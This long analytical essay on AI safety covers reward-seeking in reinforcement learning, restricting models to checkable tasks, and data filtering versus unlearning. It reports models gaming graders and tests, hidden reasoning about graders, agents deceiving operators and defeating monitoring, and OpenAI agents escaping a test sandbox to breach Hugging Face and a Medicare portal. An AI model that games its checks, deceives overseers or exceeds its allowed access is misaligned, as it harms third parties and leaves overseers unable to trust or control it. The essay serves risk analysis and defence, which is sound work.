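Here, p is how often a model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style and another party doesn't, and q is how often it uses the style when the preferences are reversed. The gap is zero when p and q are equal. The promise-breaking figures would give a gap of about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to rise during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

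The method looks sound. The researchers tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But the results cover only coding tasks and one company's training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is much less capable than the leading models, so it may have been less able to work out what a grader wants. Another possibility is that o3's training was unusual.

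Some evidence from newer models is consistent with the o3 results. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders during training without writing that reasoning down. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

Training a model to cheat also seems to strengthen reward-seeking. For GPT-OSS 120b, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that rewarded cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct in the same model after similar training. These results are compatible because a model can be strongly driven to pass coding tests without having any tendency towards sabotage.

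### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training discourages tricks that work only on narrow tasks, but working out what the grader wants is useful on almost any checkable task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its authors come from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, when the amount of computation is fixed.

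Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a company can run 100,000 training attempts. If it divides them evenly among ten kinds of task, the model gets 10,000 attempts to learn the best approach to each. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only 100 for each. But if working out what the grader will check helps on every kind of task, and practice on one task carries over to the others, the model can practise that habit up to 100,000 times in either case.

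Meinke, who co-wrote the paper, had explored this idea earlier with a toy model in *Physics of RL*. The model compares attempts that involve reasoning about reward with attempts that don't. Each approach becomes more common when it scores better, and improves with practice. In simulations, adding more environments increased reward-seeking even when it was rare at the start, if reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did.

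Those conditions may not hold. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an attempt that reasons about reward, an assumption Meinke calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Training on varied tasks should also favour good general habits, such as testing a program before handing it in. Yudelson and Ivanov's models trained on a fairly diverse set of flawed tasks, but they seem to have learned a set of tricks instead of a general drive for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that motivations of this kind will arise, especially if developers use inoculation prompting.

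Still, a developer can't rely on variety to get rid of reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gets full marks on every task, so the training creates no pressure to correct it.

### Kaplan's warning

In December 2026 Kaplan responded to Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan worries that companies facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. He argued that this could be the more dangerous way to make AI more capable, because it may carry a greater risk that models depart from human intentions.

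His evidence is that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and that flawed ones appear to have contributed to some recent incidents. If a company had 3,000 environments and only 1% had a serious flaw, a model could still learn to cheat in 30 different ways.

Kaplan presents the greater risk as a possibility, and the evidence for it is still preliminary. The incidents suggest that bad environments cause trouble, but they don't show how an equally capable model with more pretraining and less reinforcement learning would have behaved. Models also learn to be honest and harmless through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so the amount of it may matter less than what it rewards.

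### Better checks and better training

Proof checkers are much harder to cheat than tests. A test of the date function can have a list of expected answers for a model to copy, but a proof checker has no such list, and a model gains nothing by submitting a proof that is plausible but invalid. Lean's kernel has had bugs, but Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked.

However, the dummy test software in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment fakes the verdict, so it would defeat a perfect proof checker just as easily as a weak test. A developer therefore has to run the checker on a computer that the model can't alter, and fix the theorem in advance so that the model can't swap it for an easier one. Both precautions are fairly easy to take.

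Developers can also improve tests by choosing new dates at random for every attempt and keeping them hidden, which makes a list of five memorised answers useless. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to learn about METR's hidden tests, so secrecy isn't a complete solution, but it makes cheating harder and therefore rarer among the attempts that training rewards.

Most useful software has no complete mathematical specification, so some flawed checks will remain. Inoculation prompting and varied safety training could help, since they aim to stop cheating from spreading even if the model still learns it. Højmark and colleagues consider inoculation prompting only a partial remedy, because models trained with it can still generalise in undesirable ways. They also warn that a reward-seeker may respond to safety training by learning what its graders want to see.

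### Confining a model that has learned to cheat

If people use a model only for proofs and check every one with a sound, protected checker, they lose little but time if the model tries to cheat. A reward-seeking model may even be quite dependable under this restriction, because only valid proofs pass the checker.

People who use a model to write code will probably test its programs much as its developers did during training, so the model may have had thousands of chances to learn how to get past such tests. Anyone who depends on the model should check its work with tests unlike those used in training, and should read any program that matters.

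Coding agents also need access to a terminal and files, which lets them do more than falsely pass a check. If Anthropic's 2025 result applies to a model, that model might sabotage a program or interfere with monitoring while working on a permitted task. A model that prints proofs and has no tools couldn't do either, even if it had the same tendencies.

A clean record on checkable work would also be a poor reason to lift the restriction, because an honest model and a reward-seeker could both produce correct proofs for years. If a government then asked for pension advice, a reward-seeker would have no incentive to give good advice rather than advice that only sounded good.

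## Which dangers a deployment restriction removes and which it leaves

A rule that confines a finished model to checkable tasks mainly reduces harm from its use, such as customers misusing it or people following advice or permitting actions that nobody has checked. Even with the rule, a thief could steal the weights and retrain them, the developer's own staff could use the model to build more powerful AI, and the model could misbehave during training and testing, before any deployment rule applies.

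METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public even if the developer only stores it or uses it internally. Safety tests for ordinary products, such as crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, focus on the point of sale. METR considers this sensible because a bad car or toy mainly endangers the people who buy it.

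### Customers and unchecked work

A rule that allows an AI to produce only proofs and tested code forbids it from writing a fraudster a thousand letters, each meant to persuade a particular pensioner to send money. It also forbids helping someone grow a pathogen. METR says that testing a model before release can prevent many harms of this kind, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

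A rule that limits a deployed model to checkable tasks still allows results that are correct but harmful, such as a working exploit. Customers can also get around the rule by disguising an uncheckable request as a checkable one. For example, a fraudster could ask for a program that prints a 300-word letter to a pensioner and supply a test that only counts the words, which the program would pass. A developer could prevent this by accepting only problems from an approved list. That would hardly affect a mathematician working on a famous conjecture, but it would make the model useless to most programmers.

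If people obey it, a rule restricting AI to checkable tasks prevents nearly all the harm from unchecked advice and from actions by a model that only returns proofs. It is less effective for coding agents, because a test at the end of the job shows whether the program runs correctly, but not what else the agent did along the way.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights is not bound by the developer's deployment restriction and can retrain the model for whatever uses it ruled out. Retraining a theorem prover to commit fraud would probably cost far less than building an equally capable model from scratch, though a model that had never learned the dangerous material might be harder to retrain.

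METR points out that training is much less reversible than deployment. If a developer withdraws a model from customers, those customers can no longer misuse it, and if the developer's own staff stop using it, the danger from internal use ends too. But the weights can still be stolen as long as they exist and security is weak, even if nobody runs the model again.

Restricting a model to checkable tasks might slightly reduce the danger that someone steals or copies it. A chatbot with a billion users needs copies of its weights in many data centres, whereas a theorem prover for a few thousand mathematicians could run in one well-guarded building. Customers who see only finished proofs would also find it harder to copy the model's abilities by distillation. But a government that wants a model for hacking would probably still want this one, even if the developer sells it only as a theorem prover.

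### The developer's own research

AI companies use their models to write training code, run experiments and look for ways to improve the next model. METR worries that misaligned agents with this kind of access could sabotage research or copy their own weights to computers outside the company's control. It also worries that the employees in charge could misuse a very powerful model for ideological or practical reasons while the public knew nothing about it.

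A rule that covers only customers does not restrict the developer's own staff. The developer could apply the same rule to them, but a lot of AI research is checkable. One measurement is enough to tell whether a new training program runs 10% faster or produces a lower pretraining loss. Finding out whether the resulting model is honest is much harder. Staff who obeyed the rule could therefore delegate much of the work of making models more capable, but would have to do much of the safety research themselves. That seems to be the reverse of what a cautious developer would want, so it would probably need a separate rule about AI research.

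Apollo Research's *About Apollo* states that some of the most severe risks may emerge inside AI companies, during training and internal deployment, long before a model is released. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR has since examined how agents behave inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitor them. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, overreached or deceived their operators. It concluded that agents had plausible "means, motive, and opportunity" to run autonomously without permission, and that fairly simple techniques could defeat the monitoring. The incidents happened at several leading companies, among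 agents that no customer was using, but we can't tell how often agents behave this way without knowing how many tasks they attempted.

### Breaches during training and testing

The best-known examples of misconduct before release involve OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

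OpenAI (2026) identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public. The other was a more capable research prototype that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident primarily to the prototype. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had switched off the filters that customers face, to measure the most that the models could do.

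The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. A company that can't keep its own agents away from its secrets may also struggle to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights. OpenAI has since said it will control access to weights more tightly.

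The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Their assigned task was to find and exploit security flaws. The results were easy to check, so a rule that permitted every checkable task would have permitted this one. The harm came from the methods the agents used.

OpenAI had also restricted the agents' opportunities by giving the test environment no direct connection to the internet, but the agents reached the internet anyway. This weakens the case for relying on technical barriers. It matters less for a model restricted to formal proofs, because a model that only outputs proofs needs no tools and far fewer connections to other computers than agents in a hacking test do.

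The Australian incident happened a month earlier, on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) does not name the model but describes it as lacking the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and explains that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

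A restriction on customers would have prevented neither incident. If OpenAI had limited its own training and testing to proofs and tested code, it would have ruled out research into medical spending, and so probably prevented the Medicare breach. Ruling out the hacking test would have had a serious drawback, because OpenAI would have known less about what its models could do. A developer has to test a model without its restrictions to learn how dangerous it is without them, so such tests need strong containment of their own.

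Training was also part of the cause. According to Axios, OpenAI found that agents in one training run had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. The agents learned this cheating before there was a finished product to restrict.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. But these cases don't prove that testing is the most dangerous route to harm. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching billions of recorded training and evaluation runs, whereas a criminal customer has good reason to hide what the model helped to do. The known damage was also limited, so the incidents are better evidence that agents can break out than that a breakout would be catastrophic.

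### A sum over the routes

How much a restriction helps depends on where the harm would otherwise have come from. Let h be the expected harm from one route without the restriction, meaning the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up. Let r be the fraction of that harm which the restriction removes. The expected harm that remains is then

remaining harm = sum over all routes of h × (1 − r).

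The table applies this to two imaginary developers, using invented figures. Each starts with 100 units of expected harm. One sells a moderately capable model to many people, so most of the danger comes from customers. The other has a much more powerful model and uses it mainly for its own research. Both restrict customers, but not staff, to checkable tasks.

| Route to harm | Fraction removed | Public model: before | Public model: after | Research model: before | Research model: after |
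|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | 80% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Unchecked advice or action | 90% | 30 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Theft and retraining | 0% | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Developer's own AI research | 0% | 5 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| Misconduct in training and testing | 0% | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 100 | 33 | 100 | 83 |

The rule removes 67% of the expected harm from the public model and only 17% from the research model, although it works equally well on each route in both cases. Even if it removed all the harm from customer misuse and unchecked work, 80 units of expected harm would remain from the research model.

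Applying the rule to staff would help more. If this removed 40% of the harm from the developer's own AI research, the research model's total would fall from 83 to 69 and the public model's from 33 to 31. The assumed 40% is modest because so much of that research is checkable and would still be allowed.

The sum includes each harm only once, under the route where it began. This takes some care because one route can lead into another. For example, an agent that misbehaves during testing might copy its own weights to a criminal's computer, and the criminal might then use them for fraud.

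Severity matters as much as frequency. Suppose customers commit 1,000 frauds a year with a model, each costing $100,000, and there is a 1% chance each year that a thief takes the weights and causes $50 billion of damage. The expected annual cost is $100 million from fraud and $500 million from theft. A restriction that stopped every fraud would reduce the total expected cost by only a sixth. Yet in 99 years out of 100 no theft would occur, and the restriction would seem to have solved the problem completely.

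Nobody knows how much of the danger comes from each source. For today's public models, misuse by customers may well be a large part, since so many people can use them. As models become more capable and companies use them for more of their research, a larger share probably comes from theft, internal use and misconduct before release. If so, a rule that restricts deployed models to checkable tasks will cover a smaller share of the danger as the total grows.

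### Keeping the strongest models inside

This problem is already causing arguments at the leading companies. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 24 November 2026). They said the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

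Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A further suggestion is to keep the full models internal but sell narrower products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), which summarises the Axios article, compares this to how both companies first deployed their most capable models.

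Keeping a model internal would stop customers from misusing it, even for tasks with checkable results. Releasing only narrower products would remove most of the same danger and still give the public some of the benefit. Neither would do much about theft, dangers from the developer's own research, or misconduct during testing. Halting training would prevent all the dangers of models that don't exist yet, but the weights of existing models would still need guarding.

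The Riemann proof is an example of how narrower products could work. Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude, and the public got a proof it could check without access to the model. But according to the same article, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. An internal model can therefore still endanger the public, even if the proofs it produces are safe to use.

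An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. This argument is right, though it is also convenient for a company that sells AI because it weakens the case against release. The prototype that drove the Hugging Face breach was never meant for the public, and keeping it internal did not protect Hugging Face.

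OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would give the company more time to test each model but wouldn't make the tests safer.

One researcher quoted in the article had the more basic worry that if companies make models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick people, and many existing safety methods will stop working. A good proof checker should remain more reliable than most methods, but the people who maintain the restriction are easier to trick than the checker. An employee who would never accept an invalid proof might still be persuaded by a model that it needs internet access to finish a valid one.

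Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article is better evidence of what insiders fear than of how likely a disaster is. But those fears are consistent with the incidents OpenAI has published.

### Fewer chances and more time

A restriction to checkable tasks can be worth having even if most of the danger comes from other sources. It is quite easy to impose on a finished model, and a 17% reduction in the risk of a catastrophe would be a large benefit.

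A deployment restriction reduces the risk of misuse partly because fewer people would use the model. Suppose one person in a million has both the skill and the desire to carry out a serious attack with it. If a million people have access, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is such a person. With 1,000 users chosen at random, the chance is about 0.1%, and vetting could lower it further. A model that only writes proofs and code would attract fewer people than a general assistant, so its developer could vet them more closely.

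Giving a model fewer tools helps in a similar way. A general office agent might have access to email, payments, calendars and customer records, and it could do damage through any of them, by mistake or on purpose. A company that uses a model only to prove theorems can remove all of these connections. A model able to break out of its environment could still cause harm, but it would have to do much more first, which would give monitors more chances to notice.

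The restriction also gives everyone time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access. This was relatively easy because no outside business depended on the model. Encryption makes the weights less useful to a thief, which addresses METR's point that a model remains dangerous even when nobody is running it.

Defenders also benefit from extra time. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models with strong hacking skills so that Hugging Face could find weaknesses in its own systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so a restriction on one company's model would give defenders only a limited period to prepare. They could still repair a lot of software in that time.

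But developers don't always use the time well. On 27 June, weeks before the breach, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity by its agents, and staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. The company later acknowledged that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

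The Medicare breach took even longer to deal with. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and the agency's staff first saw the email the next day. Until then, the Australian government could protect itself against a similar breach only if it found the flaw on its own.

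Keeping a model from the public can lengthen such delays. When millions of people use a model, some of them notice strange behaviour and report it. If only employees use it, outsiders may learn of a problem only when the company tells them or when they find an agent on their servers. METR therefore wants developers to disclose how they manage the risks of unreleased models, and recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers. It doesn't ask companies to publish everything, because it accepts that secrecy can make a model somewhat safer from theft.

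### When containment encourages stronger models

The restriction could also do harm by making people feel safe. If a company's managers believe that a model confined to proofs is harmless, they may be more willing to train a much stronger one, which would worsen all the dangers that the restriction doesn't remove.

The invented figures show how large this effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of the restriction. Suppose that a stronger model multiplies the harm from every route by m, and that the restriction removes the same fractions as before. The public model's remaining harm is then 33 × m, which reaches the original 100 when m is about 3, or when the model is about three times as dangerous. The research model's remaining harm is 83 × m, which reaches 100 when m is about 1.2, an increase of about 20%.

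This probably understates the problem. A stronger model would also be better at escaping from its environment and at persuading staff to relax the rules, so the restriction would remove less of the danger. And the danger from theft or AI research might rise faster than the danger from customers, who might do about as much harm with a model that is already superhuman at fraud as with one that is slightly better.

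It is hard to tell whether companies behave this way. Anthropic and OpenAI went on to build models they have struggled to make safe enough for release, as one would expect if keeping them internal made further training seem acceptable. But competition between the companies could have produced the same result without any false sense of security. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and a profit-seeking company might train stronger models whatever it believed about containment.

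But there is some evidence that companies sometimes slow development as well as release. OpenAI paused some of its work on models after the Hugging Face breach and delayed the release of its Astra model. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Both companies evidently know that internal models can be dangerous. A deployment restriction also reduces what a company can earn from a model, which might leave less money for training the next one.

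A restriction is most likely to give false reassurance when it appears to be working. In the fraud example, a company could go decades without an incident while most of the expected harm remained. Its managers could show an excellent safety record to anyone who questioned the next model, but it would contain almost no information about theft.

The danger of false reassurance is a reason to decide whether to train a stronger model separately from deciding how customers may use it. METR's recommendations apply before release. It wants developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do and avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. It also wants them to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, and to test for dangerous capabilities before staff begin to use a model widely. A company that can't yet meet those conditions shouldn't train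 the stronger model, even if it plans to sell only proofs.

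## Removing selected abilities during training

A developer can try to remove a model's abilities in one dangerous subject while leaving the rest intact. The aim is protection that still works if someone steals the weights or an agent breaks out of a test.

### How data filtering works

The most direct method is data filtering. The developer first defines the unwanted subject, which is difficult because a paper on how viruses spread is useful both to people who make vaccines and to people who want a weapon. The developer then labels every document, removes the unwanted ones and trains a model on the rest. Finally, the developer runs two tests to check that the model does badly on the unwanted subject and does as well on everything else as it would have without the filtering.

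Labelling is difficult because dangerous documents are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will remove 950 dangerous documents and 49,950 harmless ones. Over 98% of what it removes is harmless, and 50 dangerous documents remain. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous documents but remove even more harmless ones.

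O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, dealt with this by filtering in two stages to remove "proxy" knowledge about biological weapons, meaning related facts that are harmless enough to study openly. The first stage searched each document for words from a long list, such as "pathogen". More than 91% of the documents passed this stage and were not checked further. In the second stage, a small language model checked whether the remaining documents were really about the unwanted subject. This stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the total.

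The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on unfiltered text and the rest on filtered text. Every model got 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models weren't at a disadvantage from being trained on less text.

The test was a set of multiple-choice questions with four answers each, so a model that guesses should get about 25% right. But always choosing the longest answer got 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of other subjects, including law, history and everyday physics, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

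### Putting the knowledge back

The more important question is how easily an attacker with the weights could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the models resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

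This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is a short training run. The attack used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost little more than $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour. An attacker who could afford that could probably afford to continue for a week.

O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but expect the text to be harder to get than the chips. They note that the collection of biology papers they used for the attack, together with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it covers only fairly harmless knowledge. Dangerous text would be harder to collect, and recognising it would take experts. A government with a weapons programme has the money and the experts, but a lone attacker probably has neither. Filtering therefore seems to work best against lone attackers, who also have the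 most to gain from a model that already knows the subject.

The experiment used small models that answered multiple-choice questions and had no tools or assistant training. It therefore doesn't show that a leading company's agent would be equally hard to retrain.

### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only a few of their words are unwanted, and it can also miss those words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its training text was in English, but some pages contained a phrase or two of French, from which the model learned some basic French. A document filter could have prevented this only by removing many English pages.

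Rathi and Radford instead labelled individual tokens. For example, if medicine is the forbidden subject and a newspaper article is about a footballer who tears a ligament, has an operation and later moves to Madrid, their method removes only the words about the injury and the operation. The labelling program has to use the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

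Researchers tried two ways of handling the labelled tokens. With masking, the model still reads the tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces the tokens with a blank marker so that the model never sees them. This leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and wanted the models to stay good at biology, a closely related one. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their free-form answers to common health questions were often nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

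### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The best-known result of the paper is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model. To calculate this, Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, then estimated how much computation an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

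The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computation about 30-fold.

These figures can be converted into model sizes, because the computation for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Rathi and Radford increased both together, so dividing the computation by 7,000 means dividing each by the square root of 7,000, which is about 84. Dividing 1.8 billion weights by 84 gives about 21 million, so the filtered model was about as good in medicine as a model with 21 million weights. In most other subjects, it was still about as good as one with 1.8 billion. With document filtering, the equivalent model in medicine would have about 330 million weights.

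A model with 21 million weights is smaller than any in the main experiment, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the measurements. The true number could be quite different, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that token filtering did much more than document filtering.

The slowdown also doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge, because the filtered model has already learned English, biology and much else that helps it learn medicine. Rathi and Radford tested retraining separately, by training the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after pretraining, which is a useful advantage but far smaller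 than 7,000-fold.

The slowdown increased with the size of the model. This is encouraging, since the leading models are more than a thousand times larger than these. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip past the filter. When they deliberately changed some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter filter could compensate for this in larger models, but they would then do somewhat worse on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep.

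Rathi and Radford found that token removal made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. Some researchers have worried that an ignorant model would be harder to control, because it might not recognise a dangerous question well enough to refuse it. After the same refusal training, the model with filtered tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model with filtered documents did worse, and refused many ordinary questions too. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model can easily learn to tell words it has practised from words it hasn't. But it may not distinguish well between two forbidden subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily permit one and forbid the other.

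### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to train a new one from scratch, which could be very expensive. The cheaper alternative is unlearning, which means training the finished model further to remove the ability.

Rathi and Radford used a method called RMU for their comparison. On forbidden text, RMU training pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern so that the model can't use what it has learned. The training keeps the model's internal activity on other text as it was. A related method, circuit breaking, also scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text.

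These methods can do very well on ordinary tests. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and that filtering appears to be more robust.

The likely reason is that unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The model that had undergone circuit breaking could soon answer the dangerous questions again. The new text could hardly have taught it the answers, so it must have had them all along. The filtered models learned nothing about biological weapons from the same text. A company that trained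 an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore restore a dangerous ability by accident.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed proportionally less retraining to recover from both filtering and unlearning, and that the protection from unlearning shrank faster as models grew.

Unlearning may last if a new model is trained to imitate the one that went through it. Both papers cite work by Lee and colleagues from 2025 that used this method. The new model copies only what the old one does, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that the old one has but never uses. This worked in models with up to 500 million weights, against attacks of up to 500 steps. However, training a second model gives up part of the saving that makes unlearning attractive.

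### Kimi K3.1 Pro

All these experiments removed knowledge of a fairly separate subject from small models. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models have.

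According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general text used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is a little hard to reconcile with the security tasks unless they were meant to teach defence. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept its general coding tasks.

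Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choice while the usual defences are on. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

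The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. In log-odds, which better reflect differences between scores near 100%, the cuts removed about 27% of the gain. By either measure, the model kept most of its improvement in hacking despite the removal of the hacking material.

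If all the tasks were equally hard, a model that solves 90.5% of them within three attempts would have a success rate of about 54% on each attempt, and a model that solves 81% would have a rate of about 43%. At the lower rate, the released model would need four or five attempts to match the score the other version reaches in three. This is a rough estimate, because some tasks are harder than others, and a few may now be out of the model's reach however often it tries. But an attacker who has downloaded the model can make as many attempts as they can afford the electricity for.

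The cuts probably achieved less than complete filtering would have. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so anything K3 had learned about hacking was still in the weights when the new training began. That could be quite a lot, since K3 scored 32% on a different set of exploit tasks in a test by the American standards agency NIST, beating GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. To find out how much filtering could do, Moonshot would have to train a new model from scratch, with the security material removed from pretraining as well.

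Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company, not to make the model harmless. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been better at this kind of hacking than DeepSeek's model, and with them it is somewhat worse, so the policy achieved Moonshot's aim. But it did little to reduce the existing danger, because a criminal can download DeepSeek's model.

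### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

The contrast between biology and hacking probably isn't an accident. One of the test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used was about which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu became able to spread through the air between mammals. Nobody can work out the answer by reasoning alone, because it had to be found by experiment, and only a few papers report the result. If a filter removes those papers, the model has no other way to learn the answer.

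Security flaws are different because a programmer can find one without ever having read about hacking. Someone who knows exactly how a program stores data in memory can notice that an overlong input will overwrite whatever comes next. It's then fairly easy to choose an input that overwrites something important. Ordinary programming manuals contain everything needed for this, and a developer can't remove them from the training data without ruining the model's ability to program. Bengio and colleagues point to the same conflict, since strong coding skills are useful for both legitimate work and cyberattacks.

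A model can also fill gaps in its knowledge of hacking by experimenting. It can run a program, watch it crash, change the input and try again thousands of times an hour, all on a computer. A model that lacks a fact about a biological virus would need a laboratory. The quick, reliable tests that make a task suitable for a restriction to checkable work therefore also make the skill harder to keep out of a model. This fits Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview learned to hack.

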